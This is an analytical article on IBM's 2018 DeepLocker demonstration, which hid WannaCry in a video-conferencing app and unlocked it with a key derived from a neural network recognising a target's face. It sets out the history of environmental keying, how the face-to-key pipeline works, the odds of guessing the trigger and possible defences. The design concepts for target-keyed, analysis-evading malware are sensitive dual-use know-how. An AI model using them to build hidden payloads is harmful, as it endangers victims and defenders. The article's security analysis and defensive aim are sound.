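# DeepLocker: IBM's 2018 demonstration of malware that uses a neural network to recognise its target

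## What IBM demonstrated in 2018, and why

DeepLocker is malicious software that stays locked until a neural network recognises its intended victim. Researchers at IBM built it as a proof of concept and presented it in August 2018 at Black Hat USA, an annual security conference in Las Vegas. For the demonstration, they hid the WannaCry ransomware inside a video-conferencing application. WannaCry had paralysed company networks the year before by encrypting files and demanding a ransom for them. The application behaved normally for everybody who opened it, but in the background it fed snapshots from the computer's camera to the neural network. When one chosen person appeared on camera, the network produced the key that unlocked WannaCry, and the application ran it.

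Research scientists Dhilung Kirat and Jiyong Jang did the work with their group's manager, Marc Ph. Stoecklin, at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center. IBM announced it in a blog post on 8 August, according to SC Media's *IBM researchers developed AI powered malware to demonstrate future threat models* (2018). The talk came a day later. In *DeepLocker* (2018), their abstract in the conference record, Kirat and Jang promised a live demonstration and some countermeasures for 5 p.m. on 9 August, though some advance press reports gave the 8th.

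Reuters reported that the team used publicly available photographs of a sample target (Insurance Journal, 2018), so the target did not have to cooperate. Instead of a face, the trigger could be a voice, a location or features of the computer itself, according to IBM's blog post (2018). In SecurityWeek's *IBM Researchers Describe “DeepLocker” as a Stealthy, Evasive, Targeted Attack Methodology*, the team suggested that a journalist's writing style would also work, especially in combination with a location or an internet address.

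### Some basic terms

Malware is software written to do harm. The payload is the part that does the harm. In WannaCry, it is the code that encrypts the victim's files. The carrier application is the harmless-looking program that contains the payload, here the video-conferencing tool. The trigger condition is what must be true before the payload runs.

Encryption scrambles data with a key, a string of bits, and only someone with the right key can unscramble it. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values, far too many to try. A one-way hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from the data but nobody can feasibly reverse. A program can therefore check a password attempt by comparing its fingerprint with a stored one, without containing the password itself.

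Analysts can read a suspicious program's code without running it (static analysis), or they can run the program in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can do no damage, and watch what it does (dynamic analysis).

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations. The numbers that govern those operations, often millions of them, come from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. A network trained on photographs can tell one face from another, but an analyst who inspects it finds only numbers, with no readable description of the face.

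### Thirty years of hiding and finding

IBM presented DeepLocker as the next step in a long contest between malware writers and antivirus firms. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, antivirus programs searched files for signatures, fixed patterns of code found in earlier infections. Virus writers responded with polymorphic and metamorphic viruses, which changed their own code so that no fixed pattern would match. Antivirus firms then learned to analyse unfamiliar code and infer its purpose.

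During the 1990s malware authors began to encrypt the payload, so that the harmful instructions appeared in readable form only in the computer's memory, just before they ran. *Use of Cryptography in Malware Obfuscation* (Asghar, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) explains that a program that decrypts itself has to carry the decryption routine, and usually the key as well. However strong the cipher is, an analyst can extract both, or let the program decrypt itself and examine the result. The security industry chose to let the programs run, and built the first sandboxes to do so.

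Defenders could not block every program with encrypted parts, because legitimate software has them too, for instance to protect trade secrets. Asghar and colleagues trained a classifier to spot this kind of concealment and ran it on 200,000 malicious and 200,000 harmless programs. It flagged 10.9% of the malicious ones and 6.5% of the harmless ones. An analyst therefore learns little from the presence of encryption alone and still has to find out what is inside.

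By the 2000s, attackers were writing malware that could detect a sandbox. It looked for signs of a virtual machine or for processes typical of an analyst's set-up, and if it found any, it kept its payload encrypted and did nothing. IBM cited a May 2018 figure that 98% of the malware samples in one analysis used some kind of evasion. Defenders responded by moving some sandboxes onto real hardware, where there was no virtual machine to detect. Attackers turned to targeted attacks, in which the malware inspects each computer it reaches and proceeds only if it is the intended target.

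The standard example is Stuxnet, a worm that, according to Insurance Journal, US and Israeli intelligence agencies deployed against a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. It spread widely but checked each machine for Siemens industrial control software and a particular configuration of equipment, and it released its payload only where it found both. The check was an ordinary comparison in the code, so once the worm had escaped from its target and analysts had a copy, they could read the comparison and learn what the worm was for. *The First Step Towards Modeling Unbreakable Malware* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2020) notes that Stuxnet's targets, purpose and methods were all hardcoded, so defenders could recover them by reverse engineering (working backwards from the finished program). An analyst who knows the trigger condition can also fake it in a sandbox and watch the attack unfold.

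IBM claimed that DeepLocker closed this gap. The neural network replaced the readable comparison, and its output supplied the key to decrypt the payload, so the program contained neither a plain description of the target nor that key. SecurityWeek suggested that Stuxnet, hidden this way, would almost certainly never have been reverse-engineered, and that states could then attack with less fear of exposure.

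The history in IBM's blog post makes DeepLocker look newer than it was by leaving out earlier work. IBM wrote that even very recent targeted malware needs "predefined triggers that can be exposed by defenders". Yet James Riordan and Bruce Schneier had described environmental keying in 1998, in which a program derives its decryption key from facts about its surroundings instead of carrying the key. Attackers had used the technique too. Asghar and colleagues describe Gauss, malware detected in 2011, which had a payload locked with a key made from system information about the intended victim. Researchers tried millions of combinations and published the technical details to get help. As far as Asghar and colleagues knew in 2022, nobody had decrypted it. Gauss contained no neural network. IBM added one to derive a key from something as variable as a face, which looks slightly different each time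 a camera captures it.

### Two ways to use AI in an attack

*A Markov Game Model for AI-based Cyber Security Attack Mitigation* (Alavizadeh, Jang-Jaccard and colleagues, 2021) divides AI-powered attacks into AI-aided and AI-embedded ones. In an AI-aided attack, the attacker uses AI to prepare or run the operation. The paper's main example is an attacker whose neural network estimates the shortest route through a company's cloud system to a valuable machine. In an AI-embedded attack, the malware itself contains the model. DeepLocker is the main example of this kind. The paper also mentions botnets (networks of hijacked computers) that use neural networks to set up a covert channel to their controllers.

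For anyone checking IBM's forecasts, it matters whether the AI is embedded in the malware or used only on the attacker's own computers. Defenders who capture malware with an embedded model also have the model, even if they cannot interpret it, but an attacker's use of AI elsewhere may leave no trace. Even a steep rise in AI-aided attacks would not show that malware like DeepLocker was in use.

### What IBM wanted, and what it predicted

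Stoecklin's group mostly developed AI for defenders. He told SecurityWeek that it also had to understand "where attackers are going", and that freely available AI tools had made it quick and easy to build capable attacks. The blog post compared DeepLocker to a sniper, in contrast to the "spray and pray" approach of ordinary malware. Until then, mainly governments had been able to target malware so precisely, and IBM worried that open-source AI would let criminals and companies do the same.

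According to the post, IBM gave the talk to raise awareness that such threats were coming, to show that attackers could already build malware able to get past commonly used defences, and to offer advice on reducing the risk. IBM justified building DeepLocker with a medical comparison, saying the industry could not wait for the first real attack and had to "examine the virus to create the 'vaccine.'"

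In its post, IBM wrote that AI-powered threats like DeepLocker were "coming our way very soon" and that it was "only a matter of time" before criminals combined the publicly available AI tools with existing malware techniques. IBM added that it "would not be surprised if this type of attack were already being deployed". Stoecklin told Reuters that this type of attack was "the next big thing", and that it might have happened already and would come to light "two or three years from now". Biometric Update's *IBM researchers develop biometric malware to prepare for AI vs. AI future* repeats a broader forecast that he gave to Forbes: "Things are going to be AI vs. AI in the future."

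In eWEEK's *IBM Demonstrates DeepLocker AI Malware at Black Hat*, Stoecklin acknowledged that IBM had not seen attackers use anything like DeepLocker. The suggestion that they might be doing so anyway is hard to test, because IBM also held that such malware would be extremely difficult to recognise. If IBM was right about that, the lack of sightings doesn't show that attackers weren't using it. According to the Reuters story, nobody had caught such programs perhaps because they were too good to be caught. The same reasoning would support claims about almost any invisible threat. Stoecklin's prediction that such malware would be discovered within "two or three years" is more useful because it sets a deadline of August 2021.

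### Whether to publish

IBM does not appear to have released any code. IBM Research's *DeepLocker* (2018), the official page for the talk, has the abstract and a video but no program. IBM did release other security software. Muppidi (2018) had announced in April that the company's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a set of tools for defending AI models against manipulation, was free to download from the code-sharing site GitHub. IBM seems never to have explained why it treated DeepLocker differently, but the likely reason is that the demonstration contained live ransomware.

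IBM stressed that DeepLocker's ingredients were public, but Kirat told eWEEK that the team had written custom code and trained the model in advance. Because IBM kept the code back, someone who watched the talk would have learned that the combination worked, and roughly how, but would still have had to build it.

IBM justified publishing by arguing that defenders need warning, and at least one competitor agreed. G DATA's *Deeplocker* (2018), a response that the German antivirus firm posted on 14 August, called the demonstration "laudable" and the contribution very valuable because it showed that analysts needed new techniques. The firm also thought its products would catch such malware once it began to act, and saw no fundamental problem for the industry. The underlying idea had been in print for twenty years, so silence from IBM would not have kept it from a capable attacker. Kevin Hodges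 showed related work at a New York hacker conference that summer, according to the Reuters story. He had used open-source training tools to make an "entry-level" program that tried several lines of attack in succession.

Calls for caution predate DeepLocker. In 2016, while the US defence research agency DARPA was promoting programs that hack automatically, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged researchers in that field to consider the worst that could come of their inventions. Fortune (2016) reports that the group pointed to biologists, who have at times suspended work on dangerous organisms and who keep such work under strict laboratory controls. Two years later IBM also compared its work to biology, but to justify building the malware. Its comparison with vaccine development is a little strained, because the only known example of such malware was IBM's own. IBM's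 post recommended using AI in detection tools, setting decoys to mislead attackers, and watching for applications that behave unexpectedly. These defences were sensible but general, and it is not obvious that anyone needed a working DeepLocker to think of them.

IBM told eWEEK that it did not want to spread fear, but the publicity led to some exaggerated coverage. Paganini (2018), in *DeepLocker*, used a headline claiming that AI-powered malware was "already among us", though his report described only IBM's laboratory demonstration. Ilia Kolochenko, head of the security firm High-Tech Bridge, told SecurityWeek that he saw "absolutely no reason for panic today".

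By 2020 Ji and colleagues, a team based mainly at Chinese universities, had taken DeepLocker as the model for a general class of malware and built working examples. A skilled group could therefore do this within two years from IBM's public description, without its code. But these were academics, who also proposed defences, and their success is weak evidence of what criminals would do, since criminals have cheaper ways to make money. On this evidence, IBM's compromise of demonstrating the malware but withholding the code looks defensible. The idea it revealed was already mostly public, and the new part still took expertise to reproduce.

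## How a face becomes the key

If malware merely checks its surroundings, as Stuxnet did, an analyst can make it skip the check and attack inside a sandbox. Environmental keying prevents this by deriving the payload's decryption key from the surroundings. On the wrong computer the program derives the wrong key, so the payload stays unreadable even if the analyst removes any check.

### Clueless agents

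In *Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents* (1998), Riordan and Schneier focused mainly on mobile agents, programs that travel from computer to computer on their owner's behalf. They wrote that software is "completely and trivially observable", unlike a smart card, which can protect its secrets with tamper-resistant hardware. For example, when an agent searches a patent database, the database's owner can see what the agent's sender hopes to patent. Riordan and Schneier wanted agents that could carry instructions without revealing them, even to someone who analysed the program's code.

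In their notation, *N* is an observation of the environment, such as the name of a file, *H* is a one-way hash function and *K* is the key. The agent carries a value *M*, which its programmer has computed in advance. The simplest construction is:

if *H*(*N*) = *M*, then *K* = *N*

The agent hashes whatever it observes and compares the result with *M*. If the two match, it uses the observation itself as the key. As with a stored password fingerprint, anyone who opens the agent can read *M*, but nobody can work backwards to *N*. Another version derives the key by hashing:

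if *H*(*H*(*N*)) = *M*, then *K* = *H*(*N*)

Here the agent hashes the observation twice for the check and once for the key. If it hashed only once for both, *M* and *K* would be identical, and anyone inspecting the agent could read the key. Riordan and Schneier also showed how to combine several observations into one key, and how to derive the key when only some of them are present, such as three out of five.

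In their harmless example, an inventor named Alice has thought of a smoke detector with a snooze alarm. Her agent hashes every five-word sequence in the patent database and compares each hash with a stored value. If the agent finds "smoke detector with snooze alarm", it can decrypt its instruction to report back to her. The database's owner learns her idea only if the database already contains a description of it.

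In the next application, which they called "interesting, although malicious", Alice wants a "directed virus" that carries out special instructions only inside the network of a fictitious company, Weaseldyne. She finds out the name of one computer there, pooky.weaseldyne.com, perhaps from old mailing lists or by guessing how the company names its machines. She hashes that name to get *K* and encrypts the instructions with it. The virus requests the names of the local machines on every network it reaches and hashes each one. One of the hashes matches *K* only inside Weaseldyne. An analyst who captures the virus elsewhere can see that it hashes machine names, but would have to guess the company and the machine to read the instructions.

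Riordan and Schneier stated the method's limits. An analyst can try likely observations one after another, and anyone who has both the agent and the right environment can recover everything. According to a footnote, Riordan had by then joined IBM's research laboratory in Zurich, so IBM employed one of the inventors of environmental keying twenty years before it presented DeepLocker.

### Keyed malware before DeepLocker

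Gauss, the espionage program with the locked payload, shows how well the method can work. When Kaspersky (2012), the Russian security firm that discovered it, appealed for outside help on 14 August, it had recorded more than 2,500 infections since late May, most of them in the Middle East. According to Kaspersky's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload*, the key depended on the names of folders on the victim's computer. The analysts could read the routine that built the key, so they knew that one folder belonged to an installed program whose name began with a special symbol or a letter from a script such as Arabic or Hebrew, but they could not tell which program it was. They knew little about the payload except that it was large enough to contain an attack on industrial control systems like Stuxnet's.

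The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *On Gauss* (2012), supposed that Gauss's makers had learned from Stuxnet's exposure. He also thought that Kaspersky was wrong to ask for a world-class cryptographer. He argued that the ciphers would not be broken, and that only someone lucky, or someone with enough graphics processors to try huge numbers of folder names, would decrypt the payload. At the end of the year, Kaspersky's *Hashcat's GPU-accelerated Gauss encryption cracker* (2012) reported that Jens Steube, who wrote a well-known password-recovery tool, had released a free program for this kind of guessing.

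Malware outside espionage also used keying. Flashback, described in MIT Technology Review's *The Latest Threat* (2012), infected about 600,000 Apple computers at its peak. Its creators did not care who the victims were, but they bound each copy to the machine it had infected so that antivirus firms could not run it in their laboratories. *Impeding Automated Malware Analysis with Environment-sensitive Malware* (2012) uses Flashback to argue that other malware could adopt such protection. Paul Royal of the Georgia Institute of Technology was due to present a stronger form of it at the Black Hat conference in July 2012, and antivirus firms hoped he would leave out the details. IBM showed DeepLocker at the same conference six years later.

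In 2015, Kaspersky's *Equation Group Questions and Answers* described GrayFish, an espionage program that could unlock its next stage only with an identifier unique to the Windows folder on one victim's disk. The technique reminded Kaspersky of Gauss. By October 2025, MITRE ATT&CK's *Execution Guardrails*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, listed ten groups and programs under environmental keying. Several of them build keys from values such as a drive's serial number, a computer's name or a user's account, but at least one, Pikabot, only checks the computer's language setting and stops running if it finds certain languages.

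A computer reads each of those values identically every time, and the method depends on it.

### Why a photograph's hash is no use

A hash function is designed so that even the smallest change to its input changes its output. SHA-256, for example, turns "hello" into a hash that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. This is useful for passwords because an attacker learns nothing from a guess that is almost right.

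The same property is a problem with faces. Two photographs of one person differ in light, angle and expression, and even two frames taken a moment apart differ in a few pixels because of camera noise, so their hashes are unrelated. If Alice had keyed her virus to the hash of a photograph, only that exact image file would have unlocked it, and the camera would never produce that file again.

Ordinary face recognition copes with variation by storing a description of the face and accepting any new image that is close enough. This method doesn't suit malware meant to hide its target, because the program would have to carry the description, which an analyst could extract and compare with photographs of likely victims. The analyst could also change the program to accept a failed match. The malware instead needs to derive a key from the face itself and get the same key each time.

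Cryptographers had already worked on this problem for years, for peaceful purposes. In *Fuzzy Extractors* (2008), which expanded work first presented in 2004, Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues observed that "two biometric readings are rarely identical", though they are likely to be close. A fuzzy extractor takes a first reading *w*, such as a fingerprint scan, and produces a random-looking string *R* and a helper string *P*. Given *P* and any later reading within a fixed distance of *w*, it produces exactly the same *R*, which can serve as a key. The owner can publish *P*, because *R* remains almost perfectly random to anyone who knows only *P*. Dodis and colleagues cite earlier attempts to strengthen passwords with a user's typing rhythm (1999) and voice (2001). Fuzzy extractors are still in use, for example in *Efficient cross-domain multi-factor authentication* (2026), which uses one to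 derive keys from fingerprints, iris scans or a person's gait.

Fuzzy extractors need readings that are already close by some simple measure, such as the number of differing bits. Raw photographs of one person can be far apart, because most of the pixels change when the person turns their head. They can even differ more than photographs of two people in the same pose. A neural network can learn to ignore such differences. Three years before DeepLocker, Pandey, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Binary Encoding for Face Template Protection*, trained one so that people could use their faces as passwords. They gave each user a random string of bits and taught the network to produce that string from new photographs of the user. The system stored only the string's hash. In tests on three collections of photographs taken under controlled conditions, it recognised the right person about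 95% of the time without accepting anyone else.

### From camera image to key

IBM's written account describes the input, a face, and the output, a key, but not the steps between them. IBM wrote that the network "produces the 'key' needed to unlock the attack", and Stoecklin told SecurityWeek that once the webcam shows the right person, "a key can be derived". In general terms, turning the face into the key takes four stages.

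The process begins with the camera image, a grid of numbers for the brightness and colour of each pixel. The network condenses this grid into a much shorter list of numbers representing facial features. These features seldom correspond to anything a person would name, such as the width of a nose. Training has made the numbers depend on whose face it is and much less on the lighting or pose, so two images of the same person give similar but not identical lists. The program rounds the numbers to remove the small differences, which leaves a stable string of bits, and derives the key from that string.

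In a toy network with five outputs, each between 0 and 1, the rounding turns outputs of 0.5 or more into 1 and the rest into 0.

| Person in front of the camera | Outputs of the network | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Target, in good light | 0.9, 0.0, 0.8, 0.1, 0.9 | 10101 |
| Target, in dim light | 0.7, 0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 | 10101 |
| Stranger | 0.2, 0.9, 0.7, 0.1, 0.3 | 01100 |

The two images of the target give different outputs but the same bits, so they produce the same key. In Riordan and Schneier's notation, the string 10101 replaces the observation *N*, and the program can compute *K* = *H*(10101). The stranger's face gives 01100, which produces a different key that decrypts the payload to nonsense.

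After rounding, every bit must be correct. Suppose the target turns away from the camera and the middle output drops from 0.8 to 0.4. The string becomes 10001, which hashes to a completely different key, so the payload stays locked even though the right person is present. The network therefore has to produce outputs that round to the same bits across different images of the target. A five-bit string is also far too short for real use, since a computer could immediately try all 32 possible values.

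The finished program contains the network and the encrypted payload. It does not need to contain a photograph of the target, the string 10101 or the key, all of which stay with the attacker. The program derives the key when the target sits down at the computer and the network recognises their face.

### What an analyst would not see

IBM described three layers of concealment. An analyst who has only the network should be unable to tell what class of target it responds to, such as faces or another visual clue. An analyst who works out that it responds to faces should still be unable to tell whose face triggers it. The analyst should also be unable to tell what the payload would do once unlocked, such as encrypting files, wiping the disk or spying on the computer's owner.

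Encryption hides the payload's purpose as effectively as it did in Gauss. Concealing the class of target and the individual target depends on the difficulty of interpreting a neural network, which is a weaker protection. Cryptographers design hash functions to be irreversible and spend years trying to reverse them. Neural networks are hard to interpret as a side effect of how they work, and IBM offered no proof or measurement of how hard. Dodis and colleagues, by contrast, could state a precise bound on how much their helper string reveals.

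Of these layers, the class of target seems the easiest to uncover. IBM's claim concerns a "DeepLocker AI model alone", but an analyst would normally have the whole application, including the ordinary code that passes camera snapshots to the network, which would make faces an obvious guess. The attacker's best protection is that a video-conferencing tool needs the camera anyway, so none of this looks odd. Kirat made a similar point about the network, telling eWEEK that many applications already include machine-learning models. According to Stoecklin, the program also contains everything it needs for the attack, so it does not have to fetch a payload from the attacker's server, a connection that security tools often notice.

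IBM's team suggested in interviews that, besides a face, voice, location or writing style, the trigger could be a particular device, a particular user logging in or a certain installed application, which would single out a company or a group. Many of these triggers do not need a neural network. A login name or an installed program is an exact value, and Riordan and Schneier's method could have used either in 1998. A location also becomes exact enough if the program rounds the coordinates. A voice or writing style does need a network, since nobody says a sentence exactly the same way twice or writes two identical articles. To target a journalist, the team would have trained the AI to respond when it found many documents in that person's style on one computer. If the attacker combined several triggers, an analyst would have to reproduce every condition at once.

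IBM's addition to environmental keying was therefore narrower than the "new class of malware" described in its post. Malware could now derive its key from a noisy input, which let an attacker target a person instead of a machine. Gauss would have decrypted its payload for anyone using the right computer, while DeepLocker could recognise its target on a borrowed laptop, provided the application was installed there. The trigger condition also became harder to read. Kaspersky's analysts could at least see that Gauss checked for a folder with an unusual name, but a neural network contains no such line of code. *Foundations and applications for secure triggers* (2006) had already proposed programs whose trigger condition "must remain secret after code inspection", with formal definitions of security. IBM relied instead on the difficulty of interpreting a trained network, which made faces and voices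 usable as triggers but left open how much an analyst could learn by experimenting with it.

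## How strong the concealment was, and what defenders can do

Any input that produces the key will unlock DeepLocker's payload, even if it is the wrong person's face. IBM wrote that AI made the trigger condition "almost impossible to reverse engineer", because nobody could list every possible condition and try them all, but an analyst needs only one input that works. The strength of the concealment therefore depends largely on how often the network mistakes a stranger for the target.

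### What IBM tested

IBM does not appear to have published that error rate. The slides for the talk name Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of about 13,000 photographs of some 5,700 people, but IBM's blog post and abstract give no figures for how well the network performed. The abstract says only that the disguised ransomware "remains undetected by malware analysis tools, including anti-virus engines and malware sandboxes", without naming the tools or saying how many there were. The presenters may have given numbers aloud, since the course catalogue Class Central lists a chapter of the recording called "Analysis". SecurityWeek and eWEEK both quoted the team but printed no figures.

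Passing those tests shows little about the neural network, because malware locked with an ordinary password would have passed too. A scanner cannot read an encrypted payload, and a sandbox never unlocks it without the target's face in front of its camera.

Figures from Ji and colleagues, who modelled their own malware on DeepLocker, support this. Their payload was part of TrickBot, a well-known criminal program. On VirusTotal, a website that runs many antivirus engines at once, 57 of 72 engines flagged the bare payload. The team then hid it in four ways, only one of which used a neural network, and each version was flagged by just one engine out of 70 to 72. Encryption hid the payload from the scanners. The neural network didn't reduce detection any further, and it added 4.27 megabytes to the file, compared with 1 to 2.5 for the other methods.

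Criminals can buy this kind of protection. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) describes services that encrypt malware for customers who lack the skill to disguise it themselves. Most of these services promise to encrypt a file again once antivirus programs start to detect it.

IBM did not report any trial in which it gave skilled analysts the finished program and asked them to unlock it or name the target. It would have needed such a trial to test its claim about the trigger condition.

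### Why malware must behave differently for its target

Asghar and colleagues worked out when a disguise can, in principle, defeat detection. They judge a detector by the share of harmless programs it flags and the share of malicious programs it misses. A disguise works against a detector if it raises at least one of these rates.

They first consider a disguise that changes a program's code but leaves its output the same for every input. They prove that at least one useful detector still works against such a disguise. The detector runs each program in a known collection on a series of inputs, then stores the outputs as a fingerprint and records whether the program is malicious. To check a disguised copy, it runs the copy on the same inputs and looks up the matching fingerprint. This works however well the disguise scrambles the code. The proof assumes that a manageable number of inputs is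 enough to tell the programs apart, which is not true of all software.

Environmental keying lets malware escape such a detector by making it behave differently on different computers. Asghar and colleagues imagine an analyst who runs the malware repeatedly, each time under a set of conditions drawn from those found on real computers. The analyst will find the key in a feasible number of attempts if the chance of drawing the target's conditions is large enough, but can do no better than guess whether the program is malicious if that chance is vanishingly small.

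They give rough figures for how many values an analyst would have to try for some common conditions. American first names and surnames combine into about 2<sup>35</sup> possible user names, or 34 billion. There are 2<sup>32</sup> internet addresses of the older type, and a year contains about 2<sup>25</sup> seconds. Requiring several conditions together multiplies the analyst's work, but an attacker who wants to hit many computers has to let more conditions unlock the malware, which makes the analyst's search easier. Slowing down each attempt helps the attacker only a little, because the target's computer has to do the same work and the analyst can run many copies at once.

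The reasoning of Asghar and colleagues also applies to DeepLocker, though they don't discuss it or faces. In DeepLocker, the condition is the face in front of the camera, so an analyst can sample conditions by showing the program photographs of different people.

### Guessing the face

The false accept rate, *p*, is the share of strangers' faces that the network takes for the target's. Each stranger fails to unlock the payload with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* strangers all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

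1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If the network accepts one stranger in a thousand, an analyst who tries 1,000 faces has a 63% chance of unlocking the payload. With 3,000 faces, the chance is 95%. A computer can work through that many photographs quickly, and the analyst doesn't need to understand the network.

The 0.1% is only an illustration, since IBM's figure is unknown. *A Secure Mobile Authentication Alternative to Biometrics* (Azimpourkivi, Topkara and Carbunar, 2017) lists false accept rates of 0.1% for a login system based on sound and 0.002%, or one in 50,000, for the iPhone's fingerprint reader. The paper's own system, which uses a photograph of a personal object as the password, reached 0.0004%. The paper also converts such rates into bits, the unit for the strength of a key. A rate of one in 50,000 equals about 15.6 bits, because 2<sup>15.6</sup> is about 50,000.

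| False accept rate | Equivalent in bits | Faces for a 50% chance | Faces for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7.6 | 140 | 600 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 690 | 3,000 |
| 0.002% | 15.6 | 35,000 | 150,000 |
| 0.0004% | 17.9 | 170,000 | 750,000 |

All of these are far below the 128 bits of the key that encrypts the payload. Each additional bit doubles the number of attempts needed, so guessing a 128-bit key would take about 2<sup>112</sup> times as many attempts as finding a face at the fingerprint reader's rate.

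Ji and colleagues nevertheless claim that finding the right input is at least as hard as breaking AES-128, a standard cipher with a 128-bit key. They reason that because the key has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, there must be at least as many different kinds of image. That cannot be true of faces, because only about eight billion people, or roughly 2<sup>33</sup>, are alive. Even a perfect recogniser that gave each of them a different key would provide only about 33 bits of protection against somebody who knew to try faces.

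Their pass mark also contradicts the claim. They accepted a network as "unbreakable" if no more than 0.5% of the wrong images produced the key, and at that rate an analyst who tried 600 faces would probably find one that did. Their network did better, producing the key for none of 1,757 images of other people. But with a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.17%, at which 400 faces would give the analyst an even chance of getting the key.

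The calculation assumes that the analyst knows the trigger is a face, which is easy to guess from DeepLocker's camera code. It would be harder to guess if the network also received sound, location and a list of installed programs. Asghar and colleagues note that a program can read many facts about a computer and use only a few of them, and that an analyst who cannot tell which ones matter has to reproduce them all. If the malware required both a face and one of 10,000 possible locations, an analyst who needed 3,000 faces would need up to 30 million combinations. That is still a small number for a computer, but each further condition multiplies it again.

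The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. Three thousand photographs of a hundred people amount to fewer than 3,000 independent attempts, because a network that rejects someone once will probably reject them again. The network is also more likely to mistake someone for the target if they look similar, so a collection with few people of the target's age, sex and ancestry will do worse than the formula predicts. An analyst with some idea of who the target is can do much better by starting with photographs of likely victims.

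If a stranger's face unlocks the payload, the analyst learns what the attack does but not who the target is. However, the analyst now has the correct key and can test how reliably different people's photographs produce it. If the target is among the people tested, their photographs should produce the key more reliably than the others'.

### Strict and lenient recognisers

An attacker can lower the false accept rate by making the network stricter, but this raises the false reject rate, the share of the target's own images that fail to produce the key. This is because a stricter network is more likely to reject the target in bad light or with a turned head. Ji and colleagues tested their network on 1,317 photographs of the actor Tom Cruise, and 98.5% produced the key.

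A phone has to recognise its owner almost every time, or the owner will stop using the feature, but malware can keep checking until it gets a match. If the network missed the target in half of all snapshots, the chance of missing ten in a row would be only 0.1%, provided the snapshots were independent. Frames from a single call are not independent, but snapshots from calls on different days are closer to it. An attacker can therefore use a much stricter setting than a phone maker could, which makes guessing harder than one would expect from the error rates of login systems.

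The attacker also has a strong reason to keep the false accept rate low. IBM imagined millions of people downloading the infected application. At a rate of 0.1%, checking one snapshot of each of a million users would set off the ransomware on about 1,000 wrong computers, and the attack would be discovered within days. Even the fingerprint reader's rate would produce about 20 unintended victims. To expect fewer than one, the attacker would need a rate below one in a million, and an analyst would then need about three million different faces for a 95% chance of a false match. A large security firm or a government could probably manage that, but an ordinary analyst with a suspicious file could not.

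IBM's claim was therefore too strong when the malware recognises its target by face alone. Defeating the network would have been far easier than breaking the encryption, but without knowing the network's error rate, nobody can tell whether it would have taken an afternoon or a serious research effort.

### What defenders can do before the payload runs

All this assumes that somebody already suspects the application. The presence of a neural network is a poor reason for suspicion, because many harmless applications contain one. Ralf Benzmüller of G DATA suggested looking for calls to particular functions in machine-learning libraries, and said his firm could write signatures for AI-based methods once they appeared in real malware. Such signatures would have to be narrow to avoid flagging legitimate software.

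The program's use of the network's output is more revealing. A video-conferencing tool might use a network to blur the background and then display the result, whereas DeepLocker turns the output into a key that decrypts a hidden block of code. An analyst can notice this without learning whose face the network recognises, and a cautious company could refuse to install the program on that basis alone. It isn't proof of malice, because legitimate software can also lock a feature until it recognises the rightful user, as Asghar and colleagues point out.

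Unexplained use of the camera is another possible sign. Ji and colleagues note that malware searching for its target may have to read images or files unusually often, and that security software could watch for this. A calculator that opened the camera would stand out, but a video-conferencing tool would look odd only if it took snapshots outside a call.

Users can also deny an application access to the camera or cover the lens. This keeps the payload locked as long as the program gets no image of the target, but it is impractical for video-calling software, which needs the camera. Allowing camera access only during calls would not protect the target either, because their face is visible then.

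Checking where software came from works well against a fake application from an unknown website, but less well if attackers infect the real application before its maker distributes it. IBM told SecurityWeek that it would expect DeepLocker to spread this way, and gave the example of CCleaner, a popular maintenance tool that millions of people downloaded after attackers had infected it. A company that trusts software because of its supplier's reputation would have allowed the infected version.

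Besides recommending decoys, IBM told eWEEK that it was researching ways to trick AI-powered malware, but gave no details. One simple way would be to run new software on an isolated computer and show the camera photographs of the company's own executives. This test relies on the network recognising its real target, rather than mistaking someone else for the target. A network as reliable as the one Ji and colleagues built would almost certainly respond to a few good pictures of its target, so a company with fifty executives would need a few hundred pictures instead of thousands or millions. The test would miss targets the company had not thought of, and it could fail if the malware also checked the location or the computer network, unless the company reproduced those too.

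IBM's advice to watch for applications that behave unexpectedly is less useful against DeepLocker, because every copy behaves alike until one meets the target. Monitoring many users' devices would reveal a difference only when a copy unlocked its payload. If the attacker wanted a single victim, the warning would come too late to protect that victim, though investigators would know which application to examine.

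### Catching the payload once it runs

Benzmüller thought late detection was good enough. He accepted that analysts might be unable to follow the network's decisions, but argued that DeepLocker did not change what the ransomware did afterwards. G DATA's software watches for programs that delete many of the backup copies Windows keeps for recovering files. If a program suddenly starts encrypting a lot of data without any user action, the software stops it or asks the user whether to continue. Benzmüller said this would have caught WannaCry however well it was hidden, and concluded that "you don't need a new AI engine to fend off AI-based attacks".

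He was speaking for G DATA, which sells such software and reported no test against DeepLocker. His argument is still convincing for the ransomware IBM used. WannaCry is conspicuous once it starts, and a user who loses only a few files before the software stops it has escaped most of the harm.

But behaviour-based detection works only once the payload runs, and IBM's demonstration was about hiding the payload until then. In the meantime, the attacker can spread the program widely and wait, while defenders have no malicious behaviour to observe. The payload could also be less conspicuous than ransomware. A program that copied a few documents would not encrypt files or delete backups, so G DATA's two warning signs would not appear. SecurityWeek raised the possibility of a payload that destroyed the target's computer and removed the evidence of the attack.

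Ilia Kolochenko, the security executive who saw no reason for panic, told SecurityWeek that AI was still far from being able to "outperform the brain of a criminal hacker". He said it would not invent substantially new hacking techniques, and that existing defences could reliably deal with whatever it did produce. This judgement about AI hacking in general has little bearing on DeepLocker, because people planned the attack and chose the victim. The network only had to recognise a face, which AI could already do in 2018.

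## How AI-enabled malware developed after 2018

DeepLocker used AI only to recognise its target. In the AI-enabled malware that security firms have reported since then, AI has mostly been used instead to write the code, answer the program's queries while it runs, choose the next step or run the whole operation.

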